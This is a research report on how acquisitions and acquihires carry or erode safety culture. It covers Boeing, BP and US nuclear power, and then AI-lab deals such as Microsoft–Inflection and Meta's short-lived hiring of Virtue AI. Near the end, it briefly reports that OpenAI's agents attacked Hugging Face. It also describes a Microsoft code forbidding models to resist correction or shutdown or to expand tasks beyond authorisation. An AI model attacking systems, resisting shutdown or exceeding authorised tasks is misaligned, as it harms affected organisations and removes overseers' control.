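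BP disagreed, and a spokesperson points out in EHS Today's *CSB* that the company's own investigation had not identified budget decisions as a root cause. But BP had known about some of the dangers. Many of the problems that led to the accident had already appeared in its internal audits and investigations, according to Dittrick (2007) in *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*.

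A separate inquiry, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by former Secretary of State James Baker, examined all five of BP's American refineries. It concentrated on process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and toxic leaks rather than everyday injuries such as falls. EHS Today's *Panel Finds BP Lacking in Safety Leadership* (2007) quotes its conclusion that BP had not adequately established process safety as a core value across the five sites. The panel found that managers had overloaded staff with company-wide initiatives and that frequent changes of plant manager had weakened process safety, notably at Texas City, Whiting and Toledo. It found no evidence that managers had deliberately withheld money.

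The other two refineries, Cherry Point and Carson, did better. Staff at Cherry Point described a very open and trusting environment, and Carson's was generally positive. Both had belonged to another oil company, Arco, and the panel noted that their cultures predated BP's purchase, according to Latest Market Buzz (2007), a blog that reposted a MarketWatch article. BP's refineries therefore had quite different cultures some years after it bought them. Toledo had not come from Amoco, so Amoco's habits can't explain all the problems either.

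This comparison suggests that good habits can survive a takeover, but money may explain part of the difference. BP bought Arco in 2000, after ordering the 25% cut, so the two refineries may have escaped that cut and had more to spend on maintenance and training.

### Navy officers in nuclear power

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in March 1979, the companies that owned America's nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect them. Its first president, Eugene Wilkinson, was a retired vice admiral who had been the first captain of the nuclear submarine *Nautilus*. His successor, Zack Pate, and many of their staff had also served in the nuclear Navy. Joseph Rees tells this story in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*.

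Many power companies had been running reactors much as they ran coal plants, where a breakdown costs money but rarely endangers people nearby. The nuclear Navy relied on written procedures, frequent exams and drills, and prompt reporting of small faults. INPO's inspectors looked for these practices at civilian plants, and the companies hired former Navy officers to help run them.

But a Navy background wasn't enough by itself. All four operators in the control room when the Three Mile Island accident began had served in the nuclear Navy. The reactor was losing water through a stuck valve, but their instruments suggested that a tank connected to it was filling up. They had been trained never to let that tank fill completely, so they cut back the emergency cooling water, and the core overheated. They went wrong by relying on their training in an unfamiliar situation, much as the adjusters in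 the call-centre study did by relying on their experience at other insurers.

The officers at INPO had authority over how whole companies ran their plants, which the operators had lacked. Rees attributes this authority largely to the companies' shared fate. Another serious accident could turn the public and the government against every reactor in the country, so each company had a reason to want careless companies to improve. INPO rated the plants and showed the results to a yearly meeting of chief executives, where those with bad ratings had to face their peers. The industry's mutual insurer also required plant owners to belong to INPO.

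Peer pressure from INPO seems to have worked best when a regulator was ready to act if that pressure failed. INPO could not close a plant, but the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission could. The owner of Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant, had failed to act on INPO's criticism for years. In March 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner that its corporate culture had to change fundamentally, and the company's chief executive and president soon left.

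Reactors had far fewer unplanned shutdowns by the end of the 1980s. The former Navy officers probably helped, but the commission had also demanded better training and control rooms after Three Mile Island. The stricter habits did not take hold everywhere. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid.

### Control, measurement and the power to stop work

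The table compares the three cases.

| | Boeing | BP | US nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gained control | The acquired firm's chief executive took the second-highest post | The buyer's executives | Former Navy officers ran INPO, while the power companies kept their plants |
| What leaders watched | Costs, schedules and the share price | Costs and injury rates | Plant ratings and unplanned shutdowns |
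| Who could stop work | The FAA, and Boeing employees who approved designs for it | Plant managers, but repeated audit findings did not lead them to do so | The plants' managers and the federal regulator |

None of these cases involved a large number of ordinary recruits changing the culture. Stonecipher, BP's executives and Wilkinson all held senior posts from the start. This fits the earlier argument that managers' norms matter more than headcount, although inquiries and histories tend to focus on leaders and might miss the influence of junior staff.

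BP tracked the wrong safety measure. Izundu quotes the Baker panel's finding that the company took falling injury rates as a sign of acceptable process safety. Injuries happen often enough to count every month, but a refinery may go decades without a major explosion. The government's workplace safety regulator made a similar mistake. According to Convenience Store News' *BP, OSHA Get 'F' in Government's Final Report*, it had concentrated on sites with high injury rates and paid less attention to rare catastrophes. An AI lab could make the same mistake if it counted how often its chatbot gave offensive answers and took a falling number as evidence that its models couldn't help anyone build a weapon.

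Pay also affects what managers focus on. The FAA's expert panel calculated that product safety accounted for only about 4% of Boeing's annual incentive award for 2022, more than three years after the second crash.

The power to stop work does little good if people are afraid to use it. The FAA lets some Boeing employees approve designs on its behalf, and they can withhold approval. In a Boeing survey in November 2016, during development of the MAX, 39% of respondents said they had experienced "undue pressure" and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. But 90% said they felt comfortable raising such pressure with their managers. Perhaps they trusted their own managers but not more senior ones.

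Boeing later separated these employees from the design engineers. The expert panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but found that the company could still retaliate against them through salary and furlough decisions. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

INPO's inspectors were in a stronger position because the managers of the plants they inspected didn't decide their pay. The safety engineer at an AI lab in the earlier example may have the formal right to delay Thursday's launch by three weeks. But if the head of the product decides the engineer's bonus, an engineer recruited from the nuclear Navy may be no more willing to use that right than anyone else.

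### Cases chosen for their outcome

People discuss the mergers of Boeing and BP because planes crashed and a refinery exploded. To know whether mergers make accidents more likely, we would also need to count the mergers that weren't followed by a disaster and the disasters at firms that never merged. Suppose 40 of 100 manufacturers merged with a rival in the past 20 years, and two of those 40 had a disaster, as did three of the other 60. The rate is 5% in both groups, but someone who read only the inquiries into the two merged firms could easily conclude that mergers are dangerous.

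Inquiries also begin after the accident, so investigators look for decisions that might have led to it. If the Texas City refinery had never exploded, a business school might have taught the 25% cut as good management. The nuclear case, by contrast, is well known because safety improved. Nobody would have written a famous book about the institute that retired officers set up if it had achieved nothing.

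The comparison between BP's refineries is better in this respect, because Baker's panel examined all five, not only the one whose disaster prompted the inquiry. But five is a small sample, and the panel wasn't trying to measure the effect of takeovers.

Accidents may also come too late to reveal a change in culture. Boeing's first MAX crash came 21 years after the merger, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure notes that aviation safety had advanced significantly over the previous two decades. In early 2018, the MAX had no fatal crashes on record, even though the faulty design was already in service.

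## How do acquired teams differ from people hired one by one?

A lab that hires 60 engineers one at a time can ask each about safety, and each can turn the job down. If it buys a 60-person start-up instead, the founders and main investors make the decision for nearly everyone. The engineers arrive together, with their own manager and their own idea of when a product is ready. They may therefore keep their norms longer than individual recruits would, or many of them may leave before those norms affect the lab.

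### Why firms buy whole teams

Social norms lead firms to buy whole start-ups, partly through the threat of informal sanctions. For example, if a company hired away a start-up's engineers without paying its investors, those investors might be unhelpful the next time it wanted a deal. Coyle and Polsky describe the split of the price between engineers and investors as the most significant point in the negotiations. The separate question of whether the engineers share the buyer's norms could easily get less attention.

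Kim (2020), in *Organizational Mismatch*, writes that people who have worked together for years are often more productive as a group, and that an outsider can rarely tell who in a start-up did what. A buyer that takes on the whole team doesn't have to guess whom to hire. It is also hard to tell who makes a start-up cautious. A lab may admire a start-up's careful testing without knowing that it all depended on two people.

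A firm may also acquire a team to keep it away from a rival, a motive that *Startup Acquisitions* (2023) examines in a mathematical model. A company that buys a technology its rival could use better has a reason to license it to the rival. It can't license employees, so it may keep people who would be more useful elsewhere. A team hired for this reason, whether careful or careless, could have very little influence on its new employer.

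### How a team could keep its norms

Suppose a lab's safety reviewer asks for three more weeks of testing. An engineer who joined alone sees nearby coworkers accept the request and probably accepts it too, but one who arrived with 59 colleagues sees many of them roll their eyes. Members of the group remember launches that went fine without a review and can remind each other of them whenever the subject comes up.

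An acquired team also often has a founder who can speak for it. One new engineer who thinks a safety review is a waste of time may complain to a manager, while a founder who now runs a product can raise it with the chief executive. The team also has bargaining power if it is the only group that understands a popular coding product. The lab can replace one engineer who refuses to follow the review, but it might make an exception rather than lose the whole team. A group's threat to leave can be effective, as when OpenAI reinstated Sam Altman after its staff threatened to quit over his dismissal.

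A careful team could use the same power to insist on more testing. In either case, the threat only works if the members want to stay together and trust their leader, and a sale can damage both. Kim points out that ordinary employees rarely take part in the decision to sell. He cites a former PayPal executive's memoir, which recalls that he and most of his colleagues didn't know about the sale until it was final and public. Someone who joined a start-up to avoid working for a large company may feel no loyalty to a founder who has just sold it to one.

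### How many acquired workers leave

Kim tested this with US Census data on 3,700 high-tech start-ups that other firms bought between 1990 and 2011. He compared about 230,000 of their workers with 1.6 million people whom the same buyers hired individually in the same year. The two groups were similar in earnings, age and sex ratio, and everyone had worked before. He left out founders and the earliest employees, who may have had a say in the sale, and anyone who stayed with the buyer for less than two quarters.

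In the first year after the deal, 34% of acquired workers left, compared with 12% of regular hires. These figures are from before the close matching, which hardly changes them. The table shows the matched results, where each rate for acquired workers is the average for regular hires plus Kim's estimated difference.

| Share who had left | Acquired workers | Regular hires |
|---|---|---|
| By the first year | 33% | 11% |
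| By the second year | 49% | 35% |
| By the third year | 61% | 52% |

Most of the difference in turnover appears in the first year. Acquired workers who stayed past that point were no more likely to leave over the next two years than regular hires who joined at the same time. About 42% of them left, compared with 46% of the regular hires.

Kim attributes the early exits to a mismatch in how entrepreneurial the start-up and its buyer are. He scored a firm as more entrepreneurial if employees who left it before the deal tended to join young companies. Acquired workers whose start-up scored higher than the buyer were about eight percentage points more likely to leave in the first year than other acquired workers. The same mismatch made almost no difference to regular hires, presumably because they knew what they were choosing.

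The mismatch explains only a small part of the gap, though. Even without one, acquired workers were 17 percentage points more likely than regular hires to leave in the first year. These figures suggest that AI labs should expect to lose acquired staff at a much higher rate than regular recruits, even though labs are often young and fast-moving and might seem a good match for a start-up.

The Census data don't separate resignations from dismissals, so some of the people who left may have been dismissed. A buyer might keep a start-up's payroll staff for six months and then let them go. Kim found that acquired workers who left weren't much more likely to become unemployed than regular hires who left, which is some evidence against mass dismissals. But a dismissed software engineer can often find another job quickly. Toby Stuart, a professor at Berkeley, suggests in Analysis Group's *Does Acquihiring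 Lead to Better Outcomes in the Technology Sector?* that staff who own shares may also leave because the sale pays them enough that they can afford to.

Ng and Stuart (2022), in *Acquired employees versus hired employees*, reached a result similar to Kim's with different data. They used more than 30 million résumés to follow people from acquired venture-backed start-ups and compare them with similar people the same buyers had hired directly. The acquired employees left at a much higher rate. The difference was larger for senior people and those with advanced degrees, and departures were highest in critical executive, technical, business development and sales jobs.

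Kim's results on high earners are less dramatic than his description of an "exodus" suggests. Being acquired raised the chance of leaving by the second year slightly more for the best-paid quarter of staff than for the rest. But high earners are generally less likely to leave, and by Kim's coefficients this was still true among acquired staff.

A buyer can probably keep more of an acquired team by disturbing it less. *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, the published version of Kim's research, found that the retention gap was smaller for people who had been at the start-up longer, for teams whose founders stayed and for start-ups that the buyer kept structurally separate. These conditions should also make it easiest for a team to keep its old norms, so a lab that retains a careless team may have done so by leaving the team's habits unchanged.

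Buyers also seemed to learn from experience. Among firms that bought several start-ups, each earlier purchase was associated with about one percentage point less turnover when the next start-up was a poor match. The buyers did not get better at avoiding poor matches.

### Stars who bring their colleagues

Research on financial analysts gives some idea of what teams keep when they move together. In *Can They Take It With Them?*, Groysberg and Nanda followed research analysts at investment banks from 1988 to 1996. Star analysts who changed employers did worse immediately and for at least five years afterward. The decline was especially large for those who moved without any of their team. In the published version, stars who moved with colleagues showed no significant decline.

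Part of a star's skill therefore seems to belong to the group around them. An analyst who arrives with the colleagues who check their figures and know which companies to call can work much as before. If routines for testing software work the same way, a researcher from a careful lab may achieve little alone, but could rebuild the old lab's testing if three or four colleagues came too. The same would apply to a product manager used to launching quickly, who could recreate that pace more easily with former colleagues.

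But the analysts weren't assigned to groups at random. Banks may have hired whole teams only in businesses they already planned to invest in, which could explain why those stars did well. Stars who moved to banks with better resources also avoided a decline. The research measured the analysts' job performance, which is weak evidence of how long a group keeps its attitude to risk.

### Who remains after a year

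In the earlier worked example, 84% of the lab's staff would vote for three more weeks of testing. The lab then buys a start-up with 60 people, of whom only 12, or 20%, would vote that way. After a year, a third of the acquired team has left, so 40 remain. The team's overall view now depends on which 20 people left.

| Who leaves | Remaining staff who favour more testing | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A random third of the team | 8 of 40 | 20% |
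| Only people who want to ship | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| All 12 who favour testing and 8 others | 0 of 40 | 0% |

Schneider's attraction-selection-attrition theory would predict the middle case at a cautious lab, since the people who find it too slow would leave. One of Kim's interviewees felt this way after a large technology firm bought their employer in 2014. The interviewee said that at big companies "the priority is minimizing mistakes", while at small ones "we swing for the fences". The last case is more likely at a hasty lab, or if the team's careful members are senior and have many other offers.

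Even in the middle case, the remaining members are far less cautious than their new colleagues. Departures alone can't bring the team close to 84%, so the lab would still have to change the minds of those who stay. That should be easier if the founder is among the 20 who left. If the founder stays and most of the others go, the lab may end up with a senior manager who keeps the start-up's norms and leads a team the lab hired itself.

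Sixty people are too few to change a large lab's average much. In a lab of 3,000, their arrival would lower support for the extra testing from 84% to about 83%. They matter more if the lab lets them decide when their own product is ready, because then only the vote among the 40 counts.

The gap in retention between acquired staff and individual recruits also narrows after the first year. At Kim's rates, about 24 of the 60 acquired people would remain after three years, compared with 29 of 60 regular hires. The first year is therefore the best time to look for any effect of acquisitions on a lab's norms, because the team is at its largest and has had the least time to learn how the lab works.

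People who leave may affect caution elsewhere. *Hiring through Startup Acquisitions* (Kim, 2018), an earlier version of the research, found that acquired workers who left were more likely to start companies, many of which seemed to compete with the buyer. A lab that bought a careful team and then drove it out might help create a careful rival, though it could just as easily create a reckless one.

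### Purchases by AI companies

Acquisitions of AI companies have become common, but outsiders know little about most of them. Using PitchBook data, the investor Tunguz counts 5,700 purchases of AI and machine-learning companies from 2020 to 2025, of which only 21% had a public price. Purchases without a public price rose from 398 in 2020 to 1,271 in 2025. He thinks most of these were small teams absorbed by larger firms, although a missing price doesn't prove that the buyer mainly wanted the staff. The consultancy Accenture bought the most companies, 21, followed by Apple with 17.

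How an acquisition such as OpenAI's purchase of Northslope affects caution depends on whom the team reports to, whether it stays together and who can stop its releases. *Acqui-hires*, which Karim co-wrote, suggests that buyers base these arrangements partly on what the team knows. If a team's know-how was disruptive, they tended to keep the team whole and give its founder a high-status post. Otherwise, they tended to disperse it. Founders were more likely to leave early when the arrangement didn't suit the know-how. So the teams with the most unusual ideas may be the ones that stay together, which would help them keep their norms.

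### Meta and Virtue AI

In late June 2026 Meta hired the three founders of Virtue AI, Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, along with other staff. This is the clearest recent case of a lab taking in a team of safety and security specialists, and it ended quickly. The start-up sold tools for finding weaknesses in AI systems before release and for blocking dangerous actions afterwards. It had worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government's standards institute, NIST. Earlier in the year, Meta had similarly hired the team behind Dreamer, a start-up that helps people build AI agents.

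Virtue AI's leaders had more choice than most acquired workers. According to Leiphone's *为什么是 Virtue AI？*, a Chinese article from July, Meta was already a customer and other companies were also interested. Li and the team discussed whether they could keep their research autonomy, stay together and influence Meta's core systems. Meta's plans for personal agents attracted them. Such agents would act on users' behalf, so they could do more harm than a chatbot that only answers questions.

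Meta seems to have divided the founders between two managers. People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team* reports that Li and Song were to report to Nat Friedman, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Koyejo to Rob Fergus, the head of Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab. But Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops For Fourth Session* places all three in the research lab. Both articles rely on Axios' account of the same internal memo. If People Matters is right, the team no longer had a single leader to speak for it, although its members may still have worked together.

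*Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) reported on 2 October that Meta was letting the group go. A spokesperson, Andy Stone, blamed clashing work styles and said the arrangement "didn't work out as planned". He added that Meta Superintelligence Labs was still focused on safety, alignment and frontier risk. The team lasted little more than three months, though press reports say four.

"Work styles" could mean many things. The founders were well-known academics and may have expected more freedom than Meta gave them. Li also believed that safety work should begin when a product is designed and continue while people use it. Product teams used to a final check before launch might have found that intrusive. Stone spoke for Meta, and the founders may explain the split differently.

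Nothing published shows that a paper Song co-wrote on AI risk played a part in Meta's dismissal of the team, although the timing may lead some people to suspect that Meta found the team too cautious. SBS News' *AI 안전 강화한다더니…메타, 영입 3개월 만에 전문가들 해고*, a South Korean report, notes that the recent paper warned that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could lead to human extinction. The report contrasts this warning with Mark Zuckerberg's view that companies should set their own pace without outside rules. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July, so concern about the speed of AI development was evidently not enough to get someone dismissed.

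The case is a poor test of whether a careful team can make a lab more careful, because three months is barely enough time to learn how a company of Meta's size releases its products. It does show that an acquired team may leave together without choosing to, because the lab can end the arrangement for everyone at once, including members who had settled in well.

Hiring such a team may also reduce caution at other labs. Anthropic and OpenAI could use Virtue AI as an outside tester while it was independent, but they would be unlikely to let Meta employees look for weaknesses in an unreleased model. When Meta hired the founders, it was unclear whether the start-up would continue without them.

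## What happens to teams after license-and-hire deals?

License-and-hire deals have often put a start-up's leader above people who already worked for the buyer. Mustafa Suleyman, for example, joined Microsoft in March 2024 as head of its consumer AI business and was still chief executive of Microsoft AI in November 2026. Virtue AI's founders, however, joined Meta below established executives, and Meta let them go within months.

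### How the deals work

Microsoft's deal with Inflection is the best documented because Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated it. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) describes five parts of the deal, although the published version leaves out the sums and staff numbers.

Microsoft began by offering jobs to Inflection's employees, including Suleyman and his co-founder Karén Simonyan, who became chief scientist of Microsoft AI. Microsoft also paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology, so Inflection could keep using the technology and license it to others. In return for a separate payment, Inflection and its shareholders promised not to sue Microsoft for hiring the staff. Microsoft also increased Inflection's credit line and temporarily lent back some of the people it had hired to provide technical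 support.

Press reports put the deal's total at about $650 million, most of it for the licence. Inflection kept its chatbot, Pi, and appointed Sean White as chief executive.

In an ordinary sale, the buyer pays the shareholders for their shares. In a license-and-hire deal, the buyer pays a license fee to the start-up, which can pass it on to shareholders. Employees can therefore fare very differently under the same deal. Suppose a buyer hires 30 of a start-up's 100 employees. An engineer who moves gets a new salary and shares in the buyer. A colleague who stays, after four years at the start-up, may get a large payout on their shares. Someone who joined eight months ago, and whose first shares vest after a year, may get nothing and still have to keep the product running.

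A license-and-hire deal also lets the buyer leave out what it doesn't want. Microsoft told the CMA that it had no use for a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark. Such a deal is also quicker than an ordinary purchase, because the parties may not have to wait for merger approval. Regulators care about this because if a company can get most of a rival's business by hiring its staff, it can easily avoid merger rules that cover only the purchase of companies.

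### When a team counts as a business

The CMA opened its inquiry on 16 July 2024 and cleared the deal on 4 September, according to its *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry* (2024). Before assessing whether the deal harmed competition, it had to decide whether the deal was a merger. British law requires two "enterprises" to come under common control. An enterprise is all or part of the activities of a business, and hiring people and buying equipment separately doesn't count as acquiring one.

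Microsoft argued that it had only hired people. Each employee had chosen to resign and accept an individual offer, and the deal didn't require a minimum number to accept. Some had stayed at Inflection or gone elsewhere. Microsoft said it needed the licence only so that its recruits could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit. Inflection still owned and controlled its products, while the people who had moved to Microsoft were working on its assistant, Copilot.

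The CMA concluded that Microsoft had gained more than it could have by hiring the same skills on the open market, because it got a team with "established projects, priorities, shared know-how and ways of working" that could start on Microsoft's products at once. AI technology goes out of date so fast that a model is worth little without people who can develop it. The CMA therefore thought the team and its know-how would have counted as an enterprise even without the licence. The law firm Weil notes that the CMA had not considered acqui-hires of this kind in practice before.

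This is official support for the idea that, at least in product development, a group that moves together keeps something its members wouldn't bring separately. According to the decision, a person whose name the CMA withheld had handpicked Inflection's team for its interest and ability in consumer AI products. People chosen on that basis may have had quite different views about when to delay a launch.

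The CMA then cleared the deal because Pi had few British users and put little pressure on its competitors. The CMA's test concerned competition, so breaking up an unusually careful team would not in itself count against a deal.

Other regulators have had less effect. Germany's competition authority also concluded in 2024 that the Inflection deal amounted to a merger, but it could not intervene because Inflection did too little business in Germany. The US Federal Trade Commission asked questions about Microsoft's deal with Inflection and Amazon's with Adept, a start-up building AI agents that operate ordinary software, but did not block either deal.

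### Seven deals and their leaders

The table covers the main deals since 2024. Apart from Meta's investment in Scale AI, the prices come from press reports or, for Covariant, from a whistleblower's complaint to American regulators. Some prices may cover only the licence, while others may also include payments to investors and staff.

| Start-up and buyer | Date | Reported price | Staff who moved | Leader's first post | Latest known position |
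|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection, Microsoft | March 2024 | $650 million | Almost all | Suleyman: chief executive, Microsoft AI | Same title, but without Copilot (November 2026) |
| Adept, Amazon | June 2024 | $330 million | Most | David Luan: head of a new agents team | Announced his departure (February 2026) |
| Character.AI, Google | August 2024 | $2.7 billion | About a fifth | Noam Shazeer: co-lead of Gemini | Left for OpenAI (June 2026) |
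| Covariant, Amazon | August 2024 | $380 million | About a quarter | Pieter Abbeel: robotics researcher | Head of frontier model research (December 2025) |
| Scale AI, Meta | June 2025 | $14.3 billion for 49% of the shares | A small group | Alexandr Wang: chief AI officer | Head of Meta's superintelligence unit (2026) |
| Windsurf, Google | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | About 40 of 250 | Varun Mohan: coding agents at Google DeepMind | Same work (November 2025) |
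| Groq, Nvidia | December 2025 | $20 billion | About 90% | Jonathan Ross: senior technical role | Same company, at last report |

Two of these deals are unusual. Meta bought nearly half of Scale AI, so its deal was partly an ordinary investment. Groq designs chips for running AI models, and Nvidia sells chips to the labs, so Ross and his colleagues have no direct say in whether a lab releases a model.

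Within two years, Luan and Shazeer had each left the company that hired them. A leader can change a company's rules in that time, but may not be there to defend them when a launch is late and people want to relax them.

### Who arrived above whom

Suleyman reported directly to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and took over products that others had been running. Mikhail Parakhin, who had run the search engine Bing, gave up that job within days of Suleyman's arrival. At Meta, Yann LeCun had to report to Wang and left a few months later to start his own company.

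Amazon gave Luan a less dominant position. He reported to Rohit Prasad, who already ran Amazon's work on general-purpose AI, and in December 2024 he became head of a new San Francisco research lab that Amazon built around the former Adept staff. He had authority over the people he brought and those he hired, but most of Amazon's AI researchers still worked for others. A lab like this can keep a start-up's habits fairly easily, good or bad, but is less likely to spread them to the rest of the company.

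A leader can also gain authority later, as Abbeel did. He and two of his co-founders at Covariant, which made software for warehouse robots, joined Amazon to work on robotics. When Prasad's departure led to a reorganisation in December 2025, Amazon put Abbeel in charge of its research on frontier models. Unlike Suleyman and Wang, who had authority from their first day, he had by then been at the company for more than a year and had probably picked up some of its norms.

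After returning to Google, where he had spent most of his career, Shazeer shared the technical leadership of Gemini with Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, two of the company's longest-serving researchers. He had left in 2021 after Google declined, partly because of worries about safety, to release a chatbot he had helped build. Google released its own chatbot in 2023, under pressure from ChatGPT, so it had become less cautious about releasing chatbots before it hired him back.

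In the earlier worked example, new managers gradually changed the views of staff who stayed. That depends on the managers keeping their power, and Suleyman has lost part of his. The Indian Express' *Microsoft shakes up Copilot teams, Mustafa Suleyman ‘freed up’ for superintelligence push* reports that Microsoft took Copilot from him in March 2026 and gave the consumer and business versions to Jacob Andreou, a former Snap executive. The executives now responsible for Copilot report to Nadella. Suleyman said the change would let him focus on building models. It may also have reflected disappointing results, since the Copilot app had about six million daily users that February, while ChatGPT had 440 million.

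The team Suleyman brought from Inflection is harder to trace. Windows Central's *Microsoft’s latest AI hire frees Mustafa Suleyman to chase superintelligence* reports that Microsoft hired Ali Farhadi, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, to work under Suleyman. GeekWire's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026) reports that Farhadi was running the superintelligence team by August 2026. He had earlier sold his own start-up to Apple and then worked there for more than three years. Former Inflection staff may still hold important jobs at Microsoft, but Farhadi, who has no link to Inflection, now leads the group that builds its most advanced models.

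### Suleyman's position on superintelligence

Of all these leaders, Suleyman has said the most about risk. He announced Microsoft's superintelligence team in November 2025. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) defines superintelligence as AI that far exceeds human performance at all tasks. He writes that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how such a system could be guaranteed safe. Every company and government that had a system that keeps improving itself would need to control it again and again.

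He proposes "humanist superintelligence" instead. These systems would mostly specialise in one field, such as medical diagnosis, and have limited freedom to act by themselves, which he thinks would make them easier to control. He says avoiding harm comes before speed. In an interview with Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, he called accelerating at all costs "a crazy suicide mission".

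Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025) quotes him as promising in December that Microsoft wouldn't continue to develop a system that might "run away from us". This is closer to a norm about caution than anything in the essay, because it concerns when to stop. But people can disagree about whether a system might run away, and an engineer with an ambiguous test result would need to know how much evidence is enough to stop and who decides.

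Microsoft then published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. The models must never resist correction or shutdown, and must communicate in ways people can understand, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms* adds that they may not invent their own goals or expand a task beyond what someone has authorised. Microsoft accepts that these rules could make its models less capable. The draft was open for public comment for six weeks, and Microsoft plans to use the revised code to train models from 2027.

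### Did he change Microsoft's policy?

Some of Suleyman's views have clearly become company policy. He had argued against AI that imitates consciousness, and the draft code states that Microsoft's models are "not conscious" and rejects the idea that they might deserve rights. Anthropic's equivalent document calls Claude's moral status deeply uncertain, so Microsoft could have taken a different position. Suleyman had also written about the need to contain powerful technologies in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, before he joined the company.

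He also took his product ideas with him. Inflection's aim, according to a document the CMA saw, had been "creating a personal AI for everyone", and the first use he lists for humanist superintelligence in his 2025 essay is "an AI companion for everyone". This kind of continuity is easier to see in a leader who publishes essays than in the engineers who moved with him.

It is less clear that Microsoft became more cautious overall. Until 2025, its contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing its own research on artificial general intelligence and limited the size of the models it could train (Fortune, 2025). Suleyman called that "a big limitation". His promises of restraint came with the launch of a project that the contract would previously have prevented, so Microsoft had not needed a policy on when to stop building superintelligence before then.

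He has also said different things about AI that improves itself. On the day he announced the team, he told Axios that performance gains would come from self-improvement and that Microsoft was pursuing it, "and we should" (*Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, 2025). A year later he was calling it a dangerous capability, according to Abhijith M B's *Really, really nervous* (2026). The two views are compatible, but staff can learn little from them about when they ought to wait.

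Outside events may explain part of the later caution. The draft code appeared on 14 September, two days after Dario Amodei published his plan for slowing AI development. But Microsoft had been working on it for five or six months, so the work must have begun well before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 2%* reports that Nadella publicly endorsed the principle of human control when the code came out. If he already held that view in 2024, he may have hired Suleyman partly because they agreed.

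Suleyman's support for working with other labs had limits. He told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, that companies should disclose how capable their models are to responsible third parties. But he wouldn't say whether Microsoft was involved in a planned safety pact. He also listed several obstacles to having independent evaluators inside a company, including finding neutral ones and agreeing on what they would do. He dismissed Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity as "not really a helpful frame".

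Microsoft's commercial aims have meanwhile remained prominent. In August Farhadi described the superintelligence team's priorities to GeekWire as quality, cost and customers' control of their data, and said of artificial general intelligence, "I don't understand what that means." Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute* reports that Suleyman told employees in October that Microsoft's unreleased model had a stronger base than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had needed a quarter of the computing power. The comparison came from Microsoft's own tests. Staff who heard it could reasonably conclude that catching up with OpenAI mattered a great deal.

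The code has two further limits as evidence about caution. It describes how models should behave, but a lab could train a perfectly obedient model and still release it too early. It also covers only the models Microsoft builds itself, while Copilot relies heavily on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Since March, other executives have decided when Copilot's new features are ready. So Suleyman has more say over Microsoft's future models than over what most of its customers use now.

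No public account seems to describe Microsoft delaying or abandoning a model because of his promises. If Microsoft's researchers find in 2027 that a more autonomous model performs much better, and the company rejects it, that would be far better evidence than the essay.

### Risk policy at Meta, Amazon and Google

In March 2025, three months before he took charge of one of the labs competing to build superintelligence, Wang co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt. The paper compares the race for superintelligence with the nuclear arms race and argues that a country trying to win outright should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

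Meta's stated policy shifted soon after Wang arrived. Mark Zuckerberg had been a leading advocate of publishing models' weights, but in a July 2025 letter he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. Wang may have influenced this, but the letter was Zuckerberg's, and Meta also had an obvious commercial reason to keep models private. It had just spent $14.3 billion to get Wang as its chief AI officer, and keeping a model private stops competitors from using it for free.

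There is no similar sign of change at Amazon. It published a framework for severe risks from its most advanced models in February 2025, eight months after hiring Luan, but it had promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, before he came. Microsoft and Meta made the same promise. Amazon and Microsoft each published a safety framework within a year of hiring a new AI leader, so an outsider who didn't know about the Seoul promises might credit the leaders.

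Google's main safety framework also predates Shazeer's return by a few months. So of the four leaders, only Suleyman has visibly shaped his company's written policy on risk, and he had more independence to do so than Luan or Shazeer.

### The people left behind

Inflection could not continue as before, and it moved from building a companion for the public to building AI for businesses. In August 2024 it announced that it would limit how many messages free users could send Pi, to save computing power. It also let them export their data, which could make it easier to move their conversations elsewhere. Later that year, White said the company no longer intended to compete to build next-generation models.

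Adept and Character.AI made similar choices. Adept focused on selling agents built with existing models, and Character.AI gave up training its own large models from scratch because of the cost. Three start-ups therefore stopped trying to reach the frontier, which may be good news for anyone worried about a race. But the race didn't necessarily slow down, because the people and technology went to companies with much more money.

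A start-up that keeps its product after losing its best engineers may also become less safe, even if nobody changes their mind about risk. Inflection's new employees needed help from the people who had left. Suppose Pi gives a distressed user a worrying reply a week after that help ends. The person who knew why the team chose a particular safeguard now works on Copilot, and a new engineer may remove the safeguard because it seems to slow the system down. No public evidence shows that this happened at Inflection.

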